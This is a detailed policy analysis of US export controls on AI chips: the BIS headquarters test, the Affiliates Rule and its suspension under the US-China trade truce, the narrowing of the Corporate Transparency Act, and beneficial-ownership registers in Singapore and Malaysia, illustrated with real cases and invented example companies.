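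Press accounts disagreed with BIS about whether the guidance introduced anything new. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* describes it as extending the licence requirement to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A BIS spokesperson said the guidance clarified requirements "that have been in place since 2023", according to Quartz (2026). Lawyers largely agreed with BIS. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) says that the original requirement "remains in full force" and that the guidance removed an ambiguity.

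Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, blamed BIS for the ambiguity. He argued that its non-enforcement policy had let the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy Blackwell chips without a licence, which he called "a HUGE problem". A person with knowledge of the supply chain told Reuters that these companies might have received hundreds of thousands of chips (Asianet Newsable's *US Commerce Dept closes loophole for AI chip exports to Chinese firms*). Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim criticised the delay and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify (BTW Media's *Commerce closes AI chip overseas subsidiary loophole*).

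BIS has the better legal argument. It said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the requirements the Diffusion Rule had added, and the headquarters test predated that rule. In its guidance on chip diversion that month, it also treated an unknown headquarters or ultimate parent as a red flag, which would have made little sense if sales to Chinese subsidiaries needed no licence. But McGuire may be right that sellers took the announcement as permission. The estimate of hundreds of thousands of chips comes from one anonymous source, and nobody has published a count.

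BIS removed the cause of the confusion in November 2026 by formally rescinding the Diffusion Rule. In the rescinding rule, it also described the headquarters test as an existing requirement and extended the idea to data centres' large customers.

### How the Affiliates Rule counts ownership

Until September 2025, the restrictions on a listed company did not automatically cover its subsidiaries. BIS treated a branch in the same country as part of the listed company, but not a "legally distinct" subsidiary (a separate company in law). When BIS published the Affiliates Rule in the Federal Register (2025), it explained that listed companies could set up new firms faster than BIS could find and list them. BIS added several of Inspur Group's subsidiaries to the list two years after listing the group itself.

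The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company owned 50 percent or more by parties on the Entity List. Owners on BIS's separate list of military end users and some owners under Treasury sanctions also count. The rule covers direct and indirect ownership and combines the stakes of several listed owners.

Suppose two Chinese companies on the Entity List, Ash Electronics and Elm Systems, own 30 and 22 percent of Rowan Compute, an operator in Bangkok, and a Thai family owns the other 48 percent. (All names are invented.) Together the listed companies own 52 percent, so Rowan is restricted, even though neither has a majority and the family is the largest shareholder. The headquarters test would probably not cover Rowan, because its head office is in Thailand and it has no obvious parent company. If Elm sold 3 percent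 to the family, the listed companies' combined share would fall to 49 percent and Rowan would no longer be restricted.

Ash's and Elm's entries on the Entity List may have different terms. Ash might need a licence for everything subject to the EAR, with BIS presuming that it will refuse, while Elm needs one only for certain goods and BIS considers each case on its merits. Rowan would be subject to Ash's stricter terms, even if Ash held the smaller stake.

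When ownership is indirect, the rule counts a restricted subsidiary's whole stake in the next company. Suppose Ash, a listed company, owns 60 percent of Larch Holdings, which owns 50 percent of an operator called Poplar Cloud. Larch is restricted because Ash owns more than half of it. Larch's whole 50 percent stake in Poplar therefore counts, and Poplar is restricted too, even though multiplying the percentages would give Ash only a 30 percent interest in it.

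| Ownership of Poplar | Ash's economic interest | Share that counts | Is Poplar restricted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash owns 60% of Larch, which owns 50% of Poplar | 30% | 50% | Yes |
| Ash owns 60% of Larch, which owns 25% of Poplar; Ash owns another 25% directly | 40% | 50% | Yes |
| Ash owns 49% of Larch, which owns all of Poplar | 49% | 0% | No |

Ash can have a larger economic interest in an unrestricted company than in a restricted one. If Ash owned 50 percent of the first company in a chain of four, and each company owned 50 percent of the next, the last company would be restricted even though Ash's economic interest in it would be only 6.25 percent. The method does have a practical advantage, though, because an exporter can check one link at a time and disregard a holding company's stake once it has established that listed parties own less than half of that company.

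A company covered by the rule can ask BIS to exclude it, and BIS can agree if it sees no significant risk of diversion to the listed owner. BIS also made an exception for addresses that are on the Entity List without a company's name. If a parent company is restricted only because it uses such an address, its subsidiaries at other addresses are not automatically restricted. Many unrelated companies can share the address of a corporate services firm.

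### Minority stakes and unknown percentages

BIS treats a significant minority stake by a listed party as a red flag, along with other close ties such as shared board members, but does not say how large a significant stake is. After Elm's sale, the Affiliates Rule would not require a licence for Rowan to buy chips, but Rowan's supplier would still have to look into the 49 percent and into whether Ash or Elm had any say in where the servers went.

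BIS created a separate warning sign, Red Flag 29, for an exporter that knows a listed party has a stake in the buyer but cannot determine its size. The exporter has three options: find the missing information, apply for a licence, or use a licence exception in the rare case that the listed owner qualifies for one. An application must name the listed owners, describe the exporter's inquiries and explain why they failed. If BIS then finds that listed parties own less than half of the buyer, it returns the application and states that no licence is required.

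Red Flag 29 is of little use when the listed owner is completely hidden. If the Thai family in the example secretly held its shares for Ash, Rowan's supplier would have no reason to work out how much Ash owned. The supplier could still be liable, because the Affiliates Rule imposes strict liability. BIS says the rule creates "an affirmative duty" to determine the ownership of the other parties to a sale, whereas an exporter could previously check names against a list.

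### The suspension and the trade truce

China announced export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, on 9 October 2025, ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect. The controls included a rule on affiliates of companies that China had listed, which was similar in effect to the American rule, according to Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Busan, South Korea. The United States agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year and China agreed to suspend its October controls, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*.

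The suspension began on 10 November 2025. It covers listed parties' affiliates in every country, not only Chinese ones, according to Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). The rule had hardly been tested by then. A temporary licence allowed certain sales to newly restricted companies until 28 November, so some exporters never had to stop selling to them.

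BIS set the rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). In *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025) advised companies to use the suspension to fill gaps in what they knew about their customers' owners.

The rule did not return on that date. The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to extend their trade truce by two months after a summit in Washington in September 2026. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said this would give them "more time to see what we can do on the economic front". BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), published on 9 November, moved the end of the suspension to 10 January 2027. China extended its waivers for critical minerals to the same date, according to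 AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026).

This was the latest change as of early December 2026. The rule will return in January unless BIS acts again, but the matching dates suggest that its future depends more on the trade talks than on how well it works.

Trade diplomacy also affects who is on the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration was holding back more than 100 additions that an interagency panel had approved, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory chip maker CXMT, to avoid friction with Beijing. Even if the Affiliates Rule were in force, it would not cover a company's subsidiaries until BIS had listed the company itself.

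The headquarters test has not been part of the exchange. BIS confirmed it during the truce and built on it a week after extending the suspension of the Affiliates Rule.

### How the tests apply to the three incidents

The Affiliates Rule would have made no difference to Megaspeed's chip purchases, because none of its known owners was on the Entity List at the time. The headquarters test could have stopped the sales, but only if Megaspeed was actually run from China or had a Chinese parent company. It is unclear from the public record whether either was true.

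When BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List in November 2026, it also listed the company's Malaysian and Thai subsidiaries by name. Megaspeed's 2024 accounts show further subsidiaries in Indonesia and Australia, which press reports do not name among the listed companies. Had the Affiliates Rule been in force, it would have automatically restricted both if Megaspeed still owned at least half of each. The rule's absence matters more for Australia, because AI chips going to Indonesia now generally need a licence anyway. The rule would not have affected Alibaba, because restrictions pass from a listed company to the companies it owns, and BIS listed Alibaba's subsidiary Apex rather than Alibaba.

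Apex's claim on the equipment of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary does not count as ownership under either test. Now that Apex is listed, BIS might treat such a claim as a close tie and therefore a red flag, but that would require only an inquiry.

Neither test applies to Nvidia's domestic sales to Aivres in California, even if Inspur owns all of Aivres. But if Aivres set up a subsidiary in Malaysia, chips for the subsidiary would need a licence under the headquarters test, provided Inspur is the ultimate parent. The Affiliates Rule would probably restrict the subsidiary as well if Inspur owns at least half of Aivres. Since published accounts differ on the size of Inspur's stake, an exporter would probably have to deal with Red Flag 29 first.

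The headquarters test covers chips for any RiCloud AI data centre abroad, because its parent company is in Shenzhen. The Affiliates Rule would add no further restriction, since the reports on the parent do not mention an Entity List entry.

Tokyo-based Datasection would fail the headquarters test only if it had a Chinese parent, for example through its Singapore shareholder, First Plus. Tencent was reportedly a customer, but neither the headquarters test nor the Affiliates Rule covers customers. The Affiliates Rule would not apply even if Tencent bought all of Datasection, because the rule does not use the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, which includes Tencent.

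### Objections to ownership tests

Both tests depend on information that exporters often cannot get. BIS acknowledged this when it issued the Affiliates Rule, citing "opaque ownership structures and limited access to accurate ownership data in certain jurisdictions". The rule gives buyers a reason to document their owners, since those that cannot may lose the sale. This works well against a buyer that refuses to disclose its owners, but badly against one with a complete set of false documents.

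It is also hard to tell from an ownership percentage who makes a company's decisions. A listed company could control an operator through a nominee, a loan or the right to appoint its managers. Shares held by a nominee still belong to the real owner and count if someone discovers the arrangement, but the loan and the right to appoint managers do not count. British and EU sanctions rules address this by also covering companies that a sanctioned person controls by other means. But in 2023 an English appeal judge observed that, read literally, the British test might treat every company in Russia as controlled by President Vladimir Putin. A similar test for China could raise the same question about the Communist Party. BIS restricts companies based on ownership percentages and treats signs of control as a reason to ask questions. This compromise gives exporters a clear rule but lets some controlled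 companies through.

Any fixed threshold also gives owners a reason to stay just below it, as the US Treasury's sanctions rule has done. In April 2018 the Treasury imposed sanctions on the Russian businessman Viktor Vekselberg and his company Renova, which owned about 63 percent of Sulzer, a Swiss maker of pumps. Within days Sulzer bought back enough shares to reduce Renova's stake to just under 49 percent, and the sanctions no longer applied to Sulzer. The sale was genuine and the Treasury approved it, and it could be counted as a success because a sanctioned owner lost its majority. But a sham sale to a cousin or a former employee would also reduce the owner's stake on paper. BIS asked for comments on whether 50 percent was too high. With a lower threshold, owners would have to give up more shares to avoid the rule, but it would not help against sham sales.

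The most practical objection to the rule is the burden on exporters. BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would save it only 245 licence applications. But exporters have to check every foreign buyer, including those that turn out to have no listed owner. Kharon, a company that sells screening data, found that a 50 percent rule would cover thousands of subsidiaries, few of them on any government screening list. Most were in China and Russia, but hundreds were in places such as Singapore, Japan and the European Union, where an exporter might otherwise see little risk. Kharon stands to gain from stricter rules, but BIS also accepts that the checks could take more time and money than looking up names.

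BIS replies that exporters should already be doing this work. The Treasury has applied a 50 percent rule to its sanctions since 2008 and has added together the stakes of several sanctioned owners since 2014. Commercial databases and established procedures therefore exist, and BIS chose the same threshold so that companies could reuse them. Otherwise, BIS would have to find and list each subsidiary itself, and a new one would be free to buy until it was listed.

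The Treasury's experience is more reassuring for large American exporters than for companies further down the supply chain. Sanctions mainly bind Americans and transactions that pass through the United States, and banks do much of the checking because they handle the payments. Export controls continue to apply to goods once they are abroad. A distributor in Singapore that resells a server in local currency may never have had to screen for the Treasury's rule, yet under the Affiliates Rule it would be strictly liable for knowing who owns its customer.

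## The Corporate Transparency Act: the US ownership register and its narrowing

The United States began compiling a register of company owners in January 2024 under the Corporate Transparency Act, an anti-money-laundering law that Congress had passed three years earlier. Companies had to name their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau. Federal investigators could search the register, but chip exporters never could, although it would have helped them check who owned a buyer. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company created in the United States, including Chinese-owned ones, and in August 2026 it made the exemption permanent.

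### What companies had to report

The Act covered corporations, limited liability companies (LLCs) and similar entities created by filing a document with a US state or tribe, as well as foreign companies that registered to do business in a state. Companies that existed before 2024 had until 1 January 2025 to report, according to the Federal Register's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025). Companies created during 2024 had 90 days, and those created later had 30.

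A company had to name every individual who directly or indirectly owned or controlled at least 25 percent of it, or who exercised "substantial control" over it. Substantial control covered senior officers, anyone who could appoint or remove senior officers or most of the board, and anyone else with substantial influence over important decisions. A company with ten equal shareholders therefore still had to name its senior officers, even though no shareholder reached 25 percent. A nominee did not count as a beneficial owner, so the company had to name the person the nominee was acting for. The control test also covered people whom BIS's ownership percentages miss, such as someone who holds no shares but chooses the chief executive.

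For each of these people, the company filed a name, date of birth, home address and the number and image of a passport or similar document. It did not have to report what percentage each person owned or, generally, the names of the companies in between. Suppose the Shenzhen businessman who owned the invented Cedar Group had used it to set up a company in California. An investigator would have found his name and address in the register but probably not Cedar's name, even though the headquarters test depends on where Cedar is based. The register could have given BIS a lead, but BIS would still have had to trace the chain of companies itself.

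Wilfully failing to report, or reporting false information, carried up to two years in prison, a fine of up to $10,000 and a civil penalty of about $600 a day, adjusted for inflation. A year's delay would have cost about $220,000 in civil penalties, roughly half the price of one high-end AI server. Prison was the stronger deterrent, at least for owners and managers whom US authorities could reach.

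### Who could read the reports

Olman-Pal notes in *CTA Update* that the database was confidential. Federal agencies could search it for national security, intelligence or law enforcement purposes. State and local police needed a court's authorisation, and foreign governments had to go through a US agency. Banks could consult a customer's report, with consent, to check what the customer had told them.

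BIS would almost certainly have qualified for access to the register as a law enforcement user. Nvidia and its server makers had no access, but they could have asked a buyer for a copy of its own report and questioned the buyer further if it refused. They would have had to trust that the copy was genuine, and FinCEN did not routinely verify what companies filed.

Agencies had barely begun using the database when the Treasury narrowed its scope. In a trial of about six months in 2024, 100 staff from four federal agencies made 1,700 searches, according to a comment to FinCEN by Open Ownership (2025), a nonprofit that advises governments on ownership registers. Only about 6 million of the 32 million companies covered had reported by then.

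### Why many large operators were exempt

The Act had 23 exemptions, mostly for businesses that already reported to another regulator, such as banks and companies registered with the SEC. The most important exemption for data centres covered large operating companies. To qualify, a company needed more than 20 full-time employees in the United States, a physical office there, and a tax return for the previous year showing more than $5 million in sales from US sources.

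Willow Compute, an invented operator in California, has 25 employees and charges about $27,000 per chip per year, the price Datasection charged in Osaka. It would pass $5 million in annual sales with 186 chips, which fit in 24 eight-chip servers. At that size, Willow would not have had to report its owners, even if one man in Shenzhen held all its shares. It also would not have had to tell FinCEN that it was claiming the exemption.

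Another invented operator, Maple Compute, has 5,000 chips and annual sales of $135 million, but only 15 employees, because a contractor maintains its servers. Maple would have had to report, since the exemption depended heavily on staff numbers, which are a poor guide to how much computing power an operator controls.

The exemption also covered wholly owned subsidiaries, so if Willow put its servers into one, that company was exempt too. It did not extend to companies that owned Willow. If the man in Shenzhen owned Willow through a Delaware holding company with no staff, the holding company would have had to name him. He could avoid this by using a British Virgin Islands company that had not registered to do business in the United States.

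Congress had considered foreign ownership when it wrote some of the other exemptions. According to the Federal Register, a dormant company could not claim the exemption for inactive entities if a foreigner owned any part of it. The exemption for large operating companies had no such condition. Open Ownership argues that this exemption was never well founded in assuming that large companies pose little risk of money laundering, and cites cases in other countries where large companies were involved in laundering.

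Investment funds run by registered advisers were often exempt too, which matters because such funds own many data centres. Open Ownership cites a 2018 case in which secrecy about private funds hid a Russian oligarch's majority stake in a US company that managed voting systems. The company appears to be ByteGrid, a data centre company that hosted Maryland's voter registration system.

### How the Treasury narrowed the Act

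The Treasury announced on 2 March 2025 that it would not enforce the Act against US citizens or domestic companies. FinCEN followed on 26 March with an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect before the public has commented on it. The rule removed companies created in the United States from the definition of a reporting company. Foreign companies registered to do business in a state still had to report, but could leave out owners who were US persons.

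FinCEN issued the final rule on 11 August 2026, and it took effect three days later. About 20,000 companies still have to report, down from roughly 32 million, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* by Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues.

FinCEN also plans to delete what exempt companies and US persons have already filed. It will identify these records partly by the type of document attached, such as a US passport, according to McDermott's *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements* (2026). Because the deletion covers reports on domestic companies, it would apparently remove the record connecting a California company to an owner in Shenzhen. FinCEN will announce when it has finished but will not confirm whether it has deleted a particular company's information.

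### The official reasons and Open Ownership's objections

The Act lets the Treasury exempt a class of companies if their reports "would not serve the public interest" and would not be "highly useful" to national security or law enforcement agencies. The attorney general and the secretary of homeland security must agree in writing. The Treasury said in March 2025 that both had done so.

Its main argument was cost. FinCEN had estimated in 2022 that filing initial reports would cost companies $21.7 billion in the first year, or about $680 each, and $3.3 billion a year after that. Most of the companies affected were small, and the Treasury considered the vast majority of them legitimate. In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Secretary Scott Bessent says the final rule removes a burden "without compromising our national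 security".

The Treasury kept the reporting duty for foreign companies because it considered them a greater security risk. But it classifies companies by where they were created, regardless of who owns them. If a Chinese group registers its Hong Kong company to do business in California, that company must report its owners. The group can avoid this by incorporating a new company in California instead, which costs about $100 in state filing fees.

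Open Ownership objects that the Treasury has not shown domestic reports lack value. FinCEN acknowledged in the interim rule that it had not yet been able to quantify the value of the lost information. Open Ownership cites the 1,700 searches as evidence of demand, though they do not show how many cases the register helped to solve. It also cites the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that banks and other firms had named more than 1.6 million US corporations and LLCs in reports of suspicious activity between 2019 and 2023. Law enforcement officials told the auditor that some investigations had stopped because investigators could not identify a company's owners.

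Open Ownership also objects that a foreign owner could use a US citizen as a nominee, or front, since US citizens no longer have to appear in any report. US states generally do not require nominees to identify themselves either. Open Ownership would have simplified the forms instead, for example by showing fewer questions to companies with simple ownership and filling in information the government already holds.

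The Treasury's cost argument is reasonable for a family bakery but has little bearing on AI chips. Few companies buy AI servers by the hundred, and a cost of $680 is negligible compared with a single order. The Treasury could have exempted ordinary small businesses and kept the reporting duty for companies with foreign owners, since Congress had already made a similar distinction in the exemption for inactive companies.

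### The constitutional challenge and the states' lawsuit

Small-business groups argued that Congress had no power to pass the Act. In 2024 a federal judge in Alabama agreed and blocked enforcement against members of the National Small Business Association. That December a judge in Texas blocked the Act nationwide. The Supreme Court suspended the Texas order in January 2025, and the last nationwide block ended in February, weeks before the Treasury stopped enforcing the Act against domestic companies.

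The Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, reversed the Alabama decision on 16 December 2025. It held that the Act fell within Congress's power over interstate commerce because it "facially regulates economic activity" (Bloomberg Government, *Corporate Transparency Act Block Lifted After Trump Rule Shakeup*, 2025). The court also rejected the argument that compulsory reports were unreasonable searches under the Fourth Amendment (Hardy, Granwell and Danch, *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of Corporate Transparency Act*, 2025).

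The association appealed to the Supreme Court with the support of 25 states. They argued that companies are "creatures of state law" and that a new administration could revive the full Act (Leddy, 2026, *Corporate Transparency Act challenges still pending as SCOTUS term wraps up*). The government asked the court not to take the case, because the final rule might have made it moot (MLex, *New rule may render Corporate Transparency Act case moot*). The court declined to hear the case and a second challenge on 5 October 2026 (MLex, *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*). This left the Eleventh Circuit's ruling in place but did not settle the question for the rest of the country.

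Three weeks later, 20 other states and the District of Columbia sued to restore the reporting duty. The states include Delaware and Nevada, two of the most popular for incorporation. Singh (2026), in *Trump administration sued over rollback of corporate ownership reporting rules*, quotes their central argument: "The executive branch cannot repeal a law by rulemaking." The states say the Treasury has exempted more than 99.9 percent of the companies the Act covered. The Treasury answers that Congress let it exempt "any entity or class of entities", so the case may depend on whether a class can include almost every company. The states have a strong point, because an exemption this broad leaves little of the database that Congress ordered.

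The states also want the court to stop FinCEN from deleting existing reports while the case continues. It was unclear whether deletion had begun, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. If the states win after FinCEN deletes the reports, companies would have to file again. Two county prosecutors brought a separate case in November, according to CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law* (2026).

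### What banks must ask

The Treasury exempted domestic companies partly because financial firms already collect ownership information. Since 2018, FinCEN's Customer Due Diligence Rule has required banks, securities brokers and some other financial firms to identify each individual who owns 25 percent or more of a business customer opening an account, and one person who manages it. The rule exempts customers that are listed US companies or regulated financial firms, but not large operating companies. A US bank opening an account for Willow would therefore have had to ask about the man in Shenzhen, although Willow did not have to report him to FinCEN.

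The bank must verify that the people named exist, usually by checking identity documents, but it can generally accept the customer's word that they are the owners unless it has reason to doubt that. A nominee with a real passport could pass this check.

Each bank keeps its own records, so BIS cannot search them all as it could have searched FinCEN's database. It can subpoena a bank once it has a company to investigate. Banks also report suspicious activity to FinCEN. Federal investigators can search these reports, and since 2022 FinCEN and BIS have asked banks to flag possible evasion of export controls. The reports can alert BIS to a company it has never heard of, but only if something about the account has made the bank suspicious.

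On 17 November 2026 FinCEN proposed three changes to the rule, described in WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). The proposal would no longer require banks to collect ownership information every time an existing customer opens another account. Banks can already skip this under a temporary FinCEN order. It would also confirm that banks may ask about immigration status and permission to work where other risks warrant it, and stop them accepting an individual taxpayer number in place of a Social Security number. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

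These changes are not aimed at export controls, but the first could matter when a company's ownership changes, as Megaspeed's did in late 2023. A bank that had recorded the old owner would not have to ask again when the company opened its next account, unless the bank had reason to think the information was out of date. WilmerHale, however, sees little value in collecting the same information repeatedly, and is probably right about most customers.

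### What the states collect

State company records do not fill the gap. California requires corporations to publish the names of their directors and main officers but not their shareholders. A bill considered by its legislature in 2024 would have added beneficial owners but did not become law. The District of Columbia, an exception, asks companies about owners of more than 10 percent. Open Ownership notes that state records vary in format, may be out of date and sometimes cost money to search.

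New York came closest to creating its own register. Its LLC Transparency Act took effect on 1 January 2026, but it uses the federal Act's definitions, so the Treasury's exemption limited it as well. State lawmakers passed a bill to restore coverage of American LLCs, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in December 2025. The state therefore applied the law only to LLCs formed abroad and registered to do business in New York, and their reports are confidential. The law never covered corporations, so it would not have applied to RiCloud AI Inc. even if the company had moved to New York.

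### RiCloud AI, Aivres and Megaspeed under the Act

| Company | Report due under the original rule? | Report due since March 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| RiCloud AI | Yes, within 30 days of incorporation | No |
| Aivres | Probably not, as a large operating company | No |
| Megaspeed International, Singapore | Only if registered to do business in a US state | Only if registered, and without any US owners |
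| Megaspeed's US subsidiary | Yes, unless it was large enough to be exempt | No, if created in the United States |

Federal agencies could have read any of these reports, as could a US bank with the company's consent, but chip suppliers, journalists and the public had no access.

RiCloud AI could not have claimed the exemption for large operating companies, because it was new and had no tax return for the previous year. It also could not have claimed an exemption through its parent, Yuxing InfoTech, which is listed in Hong Kong and not with the SEC. Under the original rule, RiCloud's report would have been due before December 2025, by which time Nvidia had made it a partner. The report would have named RiCloud's managers and anyone who owned 25 percent or more of it through Yuxing, but not Yuxing itself, which investigators would still have had to find in Hong Kong's public filings.

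RiCloud might have become exempt later if it had hired more than 20 people and earned over $5 million in the United States. Rent from servers in Indonesia would generally not have counted towards the $5 million.

Aivres, which exported billions of dollars of servers, would easily have passed the sales test if it built them in California, and a server maker of that size almost certainly has more than 20 employees. BIS would therefore probably have learned nothing about Inspur's stake from the original Act. Even a full report would not have shown the size of that stake, because companies did not have to report percentages. A US bank would have had to ask Aivres about its owners, but only about individuals with at least 25 percent. If no individual held that much of Inspur, the bank's record might have contained only a manager's name.

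Megaspeed's parent company did not have to register in California merely because it bought servers there. If Megaspeed's US subsidiary was too small for an exemption, the original rule would have required it to name anyone who owned at least 25 percent of it through Swiftdata, the Singapore company that took over Alice Huang's stake, and anyone else with substantial control. BIS could have compared those names with what Megaspeed had told Nvidia and, through Singapore's police, with Huang's account of her own role. If the report was wilfully false, US prosecutors might also have been able to bring a charge without finding any diverted chips.

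## Ownership registers in Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore and Malaysia were tightening their ownership reporting rules while the United States was exempting its own companies from reporting their owners. A private data centre operator in either country must find out who ultimately owns or controls it and report the names to the company registrar. The police can read these reports, but the public and most chip suppliers cannot. Singapore's registrar has audited very few of the reports it holds.

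### Singapore's register of controllers

Singapore companies have had to keep a register of their controllers since March 2017, and since July 2020 they have also had to file its contents with the Accounting and Corporate Regulatory Authority (ACRA), the company registrar. ACRA's *Registers of Registrable Controllers Guidance for Companies* (2025) defines a controller as anyone who has more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove the directors who hold most of the board's votes, or has significant influence over the company in some other way. This includes a person with no shares or post who regularly directs the board or the chief executive, and a founder who has left the company but whose recommendations the shareholders almost always follow.

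Shares held by a nominee count as belonging to the real owner. If two shareholders with 10 and 20 percent agree always to vote together, each counts as having 30 percent, and the company must register both. A lender or customer could count as a controller if its contract gives it an absolute veto over the company's business plan or borrowing, but not merely because it has a contract with the company.

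Singapore's register lists companies as well as people, unlike the US register. A truthful entry for Birch Holdings, the Singapore parent of the invented Malaysian operator Alder Compute, would list both the businessman in Shenzhen and Cedar Group, the British Virgin Islands company through which he owns Birch. The entry would give Cedar's registered office, but not where its managers work.

Each year a company must ask its directors, and every shareholder with at least 5 percent of the votes, who controls it, unless it already has accurate answers. They have 30 days to reply. The company then has seven days to update its own register and two business days to file the change, so a change can reach the central register about six weeks after the company asks. If a controller doesn't reply, the company enters what it knows and marks the details as unconfirmed. If it can't identify any controller,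 it enters its chief executive and executive directors instead. Since June 2025 new companies have had to file when they incorporate, and controllers must sign a statement that their details are true.

Listed companies, financial institutions and state-owned companies are exempt, as are wholly owned subsidiaries of companies listed in Singapore. Wholly owned subsidiaries of companies listed only abroad are not exempt, so Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, apparently has to report its controllers.

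### The shareholder details anyone can buy

The public can buy a basic profile of a Singapore company from ACRA for a small fee. According to Kyckr, a company that sells access to corporate records, the profile lists the shareholders and shows whether each one is a nominee. In practice buyers need a Singpass, Singapore's digital identity, so a server maker in California would probably have to use a local agent or a data vendor.

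The profile shows legal owners. A supplier that bought Megaspeed's profile in 2024 could have learned that Swiftdata held the shares, and then bought Swiftdata's profile to see its shareholders. The flag beside a nominee's name would have given the supplier a reason to ask more questions, but it would not have shown whom the nominee was acting for. The flag also appears only if someone has declared the arrangement.

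Singapore has required companies to keep registers of nominee directors since 2017 and of nominee shareholders since 2022. Since June 2025, companies have also had to file this information with ACRA. ACRA's *Registers of Nominee Directors Guidance for Companies* (2025) explains the filing requirement for nominee director information.

### Malaysia's beneficial ownership regime

Malaysia added its current beneficial ownership rules to its Companies Act in April 2024. A beneficial owner must be a natural person, and the threshold is 20 percent of the shares or votes, counting indirect holdings. Someone with a smaller stake, or none, also counts if they exercise significant control over the directors or managers. The Companies Commission of Malaysia's *Guidelines for the Reporting Framework for Beneficial Ownership of Companies*, revised in January 2025, exempt no companies, not even state-owned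 ones or foreign companies registered in Malaysia.

A Malaysian company must verify that each person named as a beneficial owner exists and really is one. It must keep supporting documents, such as copies of passports and agreements, for at least seven years after the person stops being an owner. If shareholders don't answer, the company must be able to show that it sent at least two notices. It can then name a senior manager in the owner's place, but it must keep looking for the owner. The company has 14 days to record information it receives and another 14 days to file it. A new company has 60 days from appointing its company secretary to complete the process.

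Malaysia's duty is stricter than Singapore's, where companies must take reasonable steps to identify their controllers but need not verify the controllers' identities. But Malaysia leaves most of the verification to the company and its secretary, so an operator that wants to hide its owner would be checking its own false statement.

The penalties are small for a business that buys AI servers. Donovan & Ho, a Malaysian law firm, puts the maximum fine for breaking the reporting duties at 20,000 ringgit (about $5,000), plus up to 500 ringgit for each day the offence continues. The Legal 500's *Bolstering Corporate Integrity* adds that reporting offences can also carry a general penalty of up to 50,000 ringgit, three years in prison or both. Singapore recently raised its maximum fine to 25,000 Singapore dollars (about $18,500) per offence.

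Regulations in force since 10 January 2025 limit access to the ownership information filed with Malaysia's registrar to the central bank, law enforcement agencies, government bodies buying goods or services, and firms with duties under the anti-money-laundering law. There are more than 30 categories of such firms, including pawnbrokers and racing clubs, according to lawyers at the firm Skrine in AMCHAM Malaysia's *Regulations Issued to Regulate Access to Beneficial Ownership Information of Companies* (2025). A server maker about to sell Alder $50 million of equipment generally could not apply for the names of Alder's owners.

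In Malaysia, anyone who receives beneficial ownership information must report discrepancies to the registrar within 30 days. This helps Malaysia find errors without checking every filing, but the people with most reason to look, such as suppliers and journalists, mostly cannot access the information. Transparency International Malaysia, an anti-corruption group, said the access rules had "undermined the reform's objectives", according to Malaysiakini's *TI-M*. In a letter to Malaysiakini, the registrar defended its system as consistent with international standards.

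### One request made by three people

Suppose a Singapore police officer, a US export enforcement officer and a chip seller all want to know who ultimately owns or controls Birch Holdings and its Malaysian subsidiary, Alder.

| Who is asking | Birch, in Singapore | Alder, in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore police officer | Immediate access to the central register | Must ask the Malaysian authorities |
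| US export enforcement officer | Days to two months through informal channels; ten weeks to several years through a formal request | Must ask the Malaysian authorities |
| Chip seller | Shareholder profile only | The owner's entry, if the owner authorises it in writing |

The police officer can open Birch's entry at her desk. If Birch has listed only Cedar, the officer has to find out who owns Cedar from Birch's bank, the firm that set Birch up or the authorities in the British Virgin Islands. Singapore's investigators tend to go to banks and other regulated firms anyway, according to *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026), a review of the country's defences against money laundering by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards in this area.

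The US officer cannot search the register and has to ask Singapore for help. Singapore's police aim to answer simple foreign requests within seven working days and complex ones within a month. The customs service usually takes up to a month and refused none of the 551 requests it received during the review period. The financial intelligence unit, which can search ACRA's registers for foreign counterparts, answers urgent requests within seven days and more than 98 percent of the others within 60 days. A BIS officer might have to go through another US agency, such as FinCEN, to use some of these channels.

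If the officer needs bank records or anything else that requires a court order, the United States must formally request mutual legal assistance. Singapore completes complex requests in ten weeks on average, but 108 requests had been pending for more than two years while it sought clarification. Courts can grant some orders only if the documents are likely to be of "substantial value" to the case. FATF objects that investigators often cannot know this before they see the documents, while Singapore says it reads the phrase to mean "relevant".

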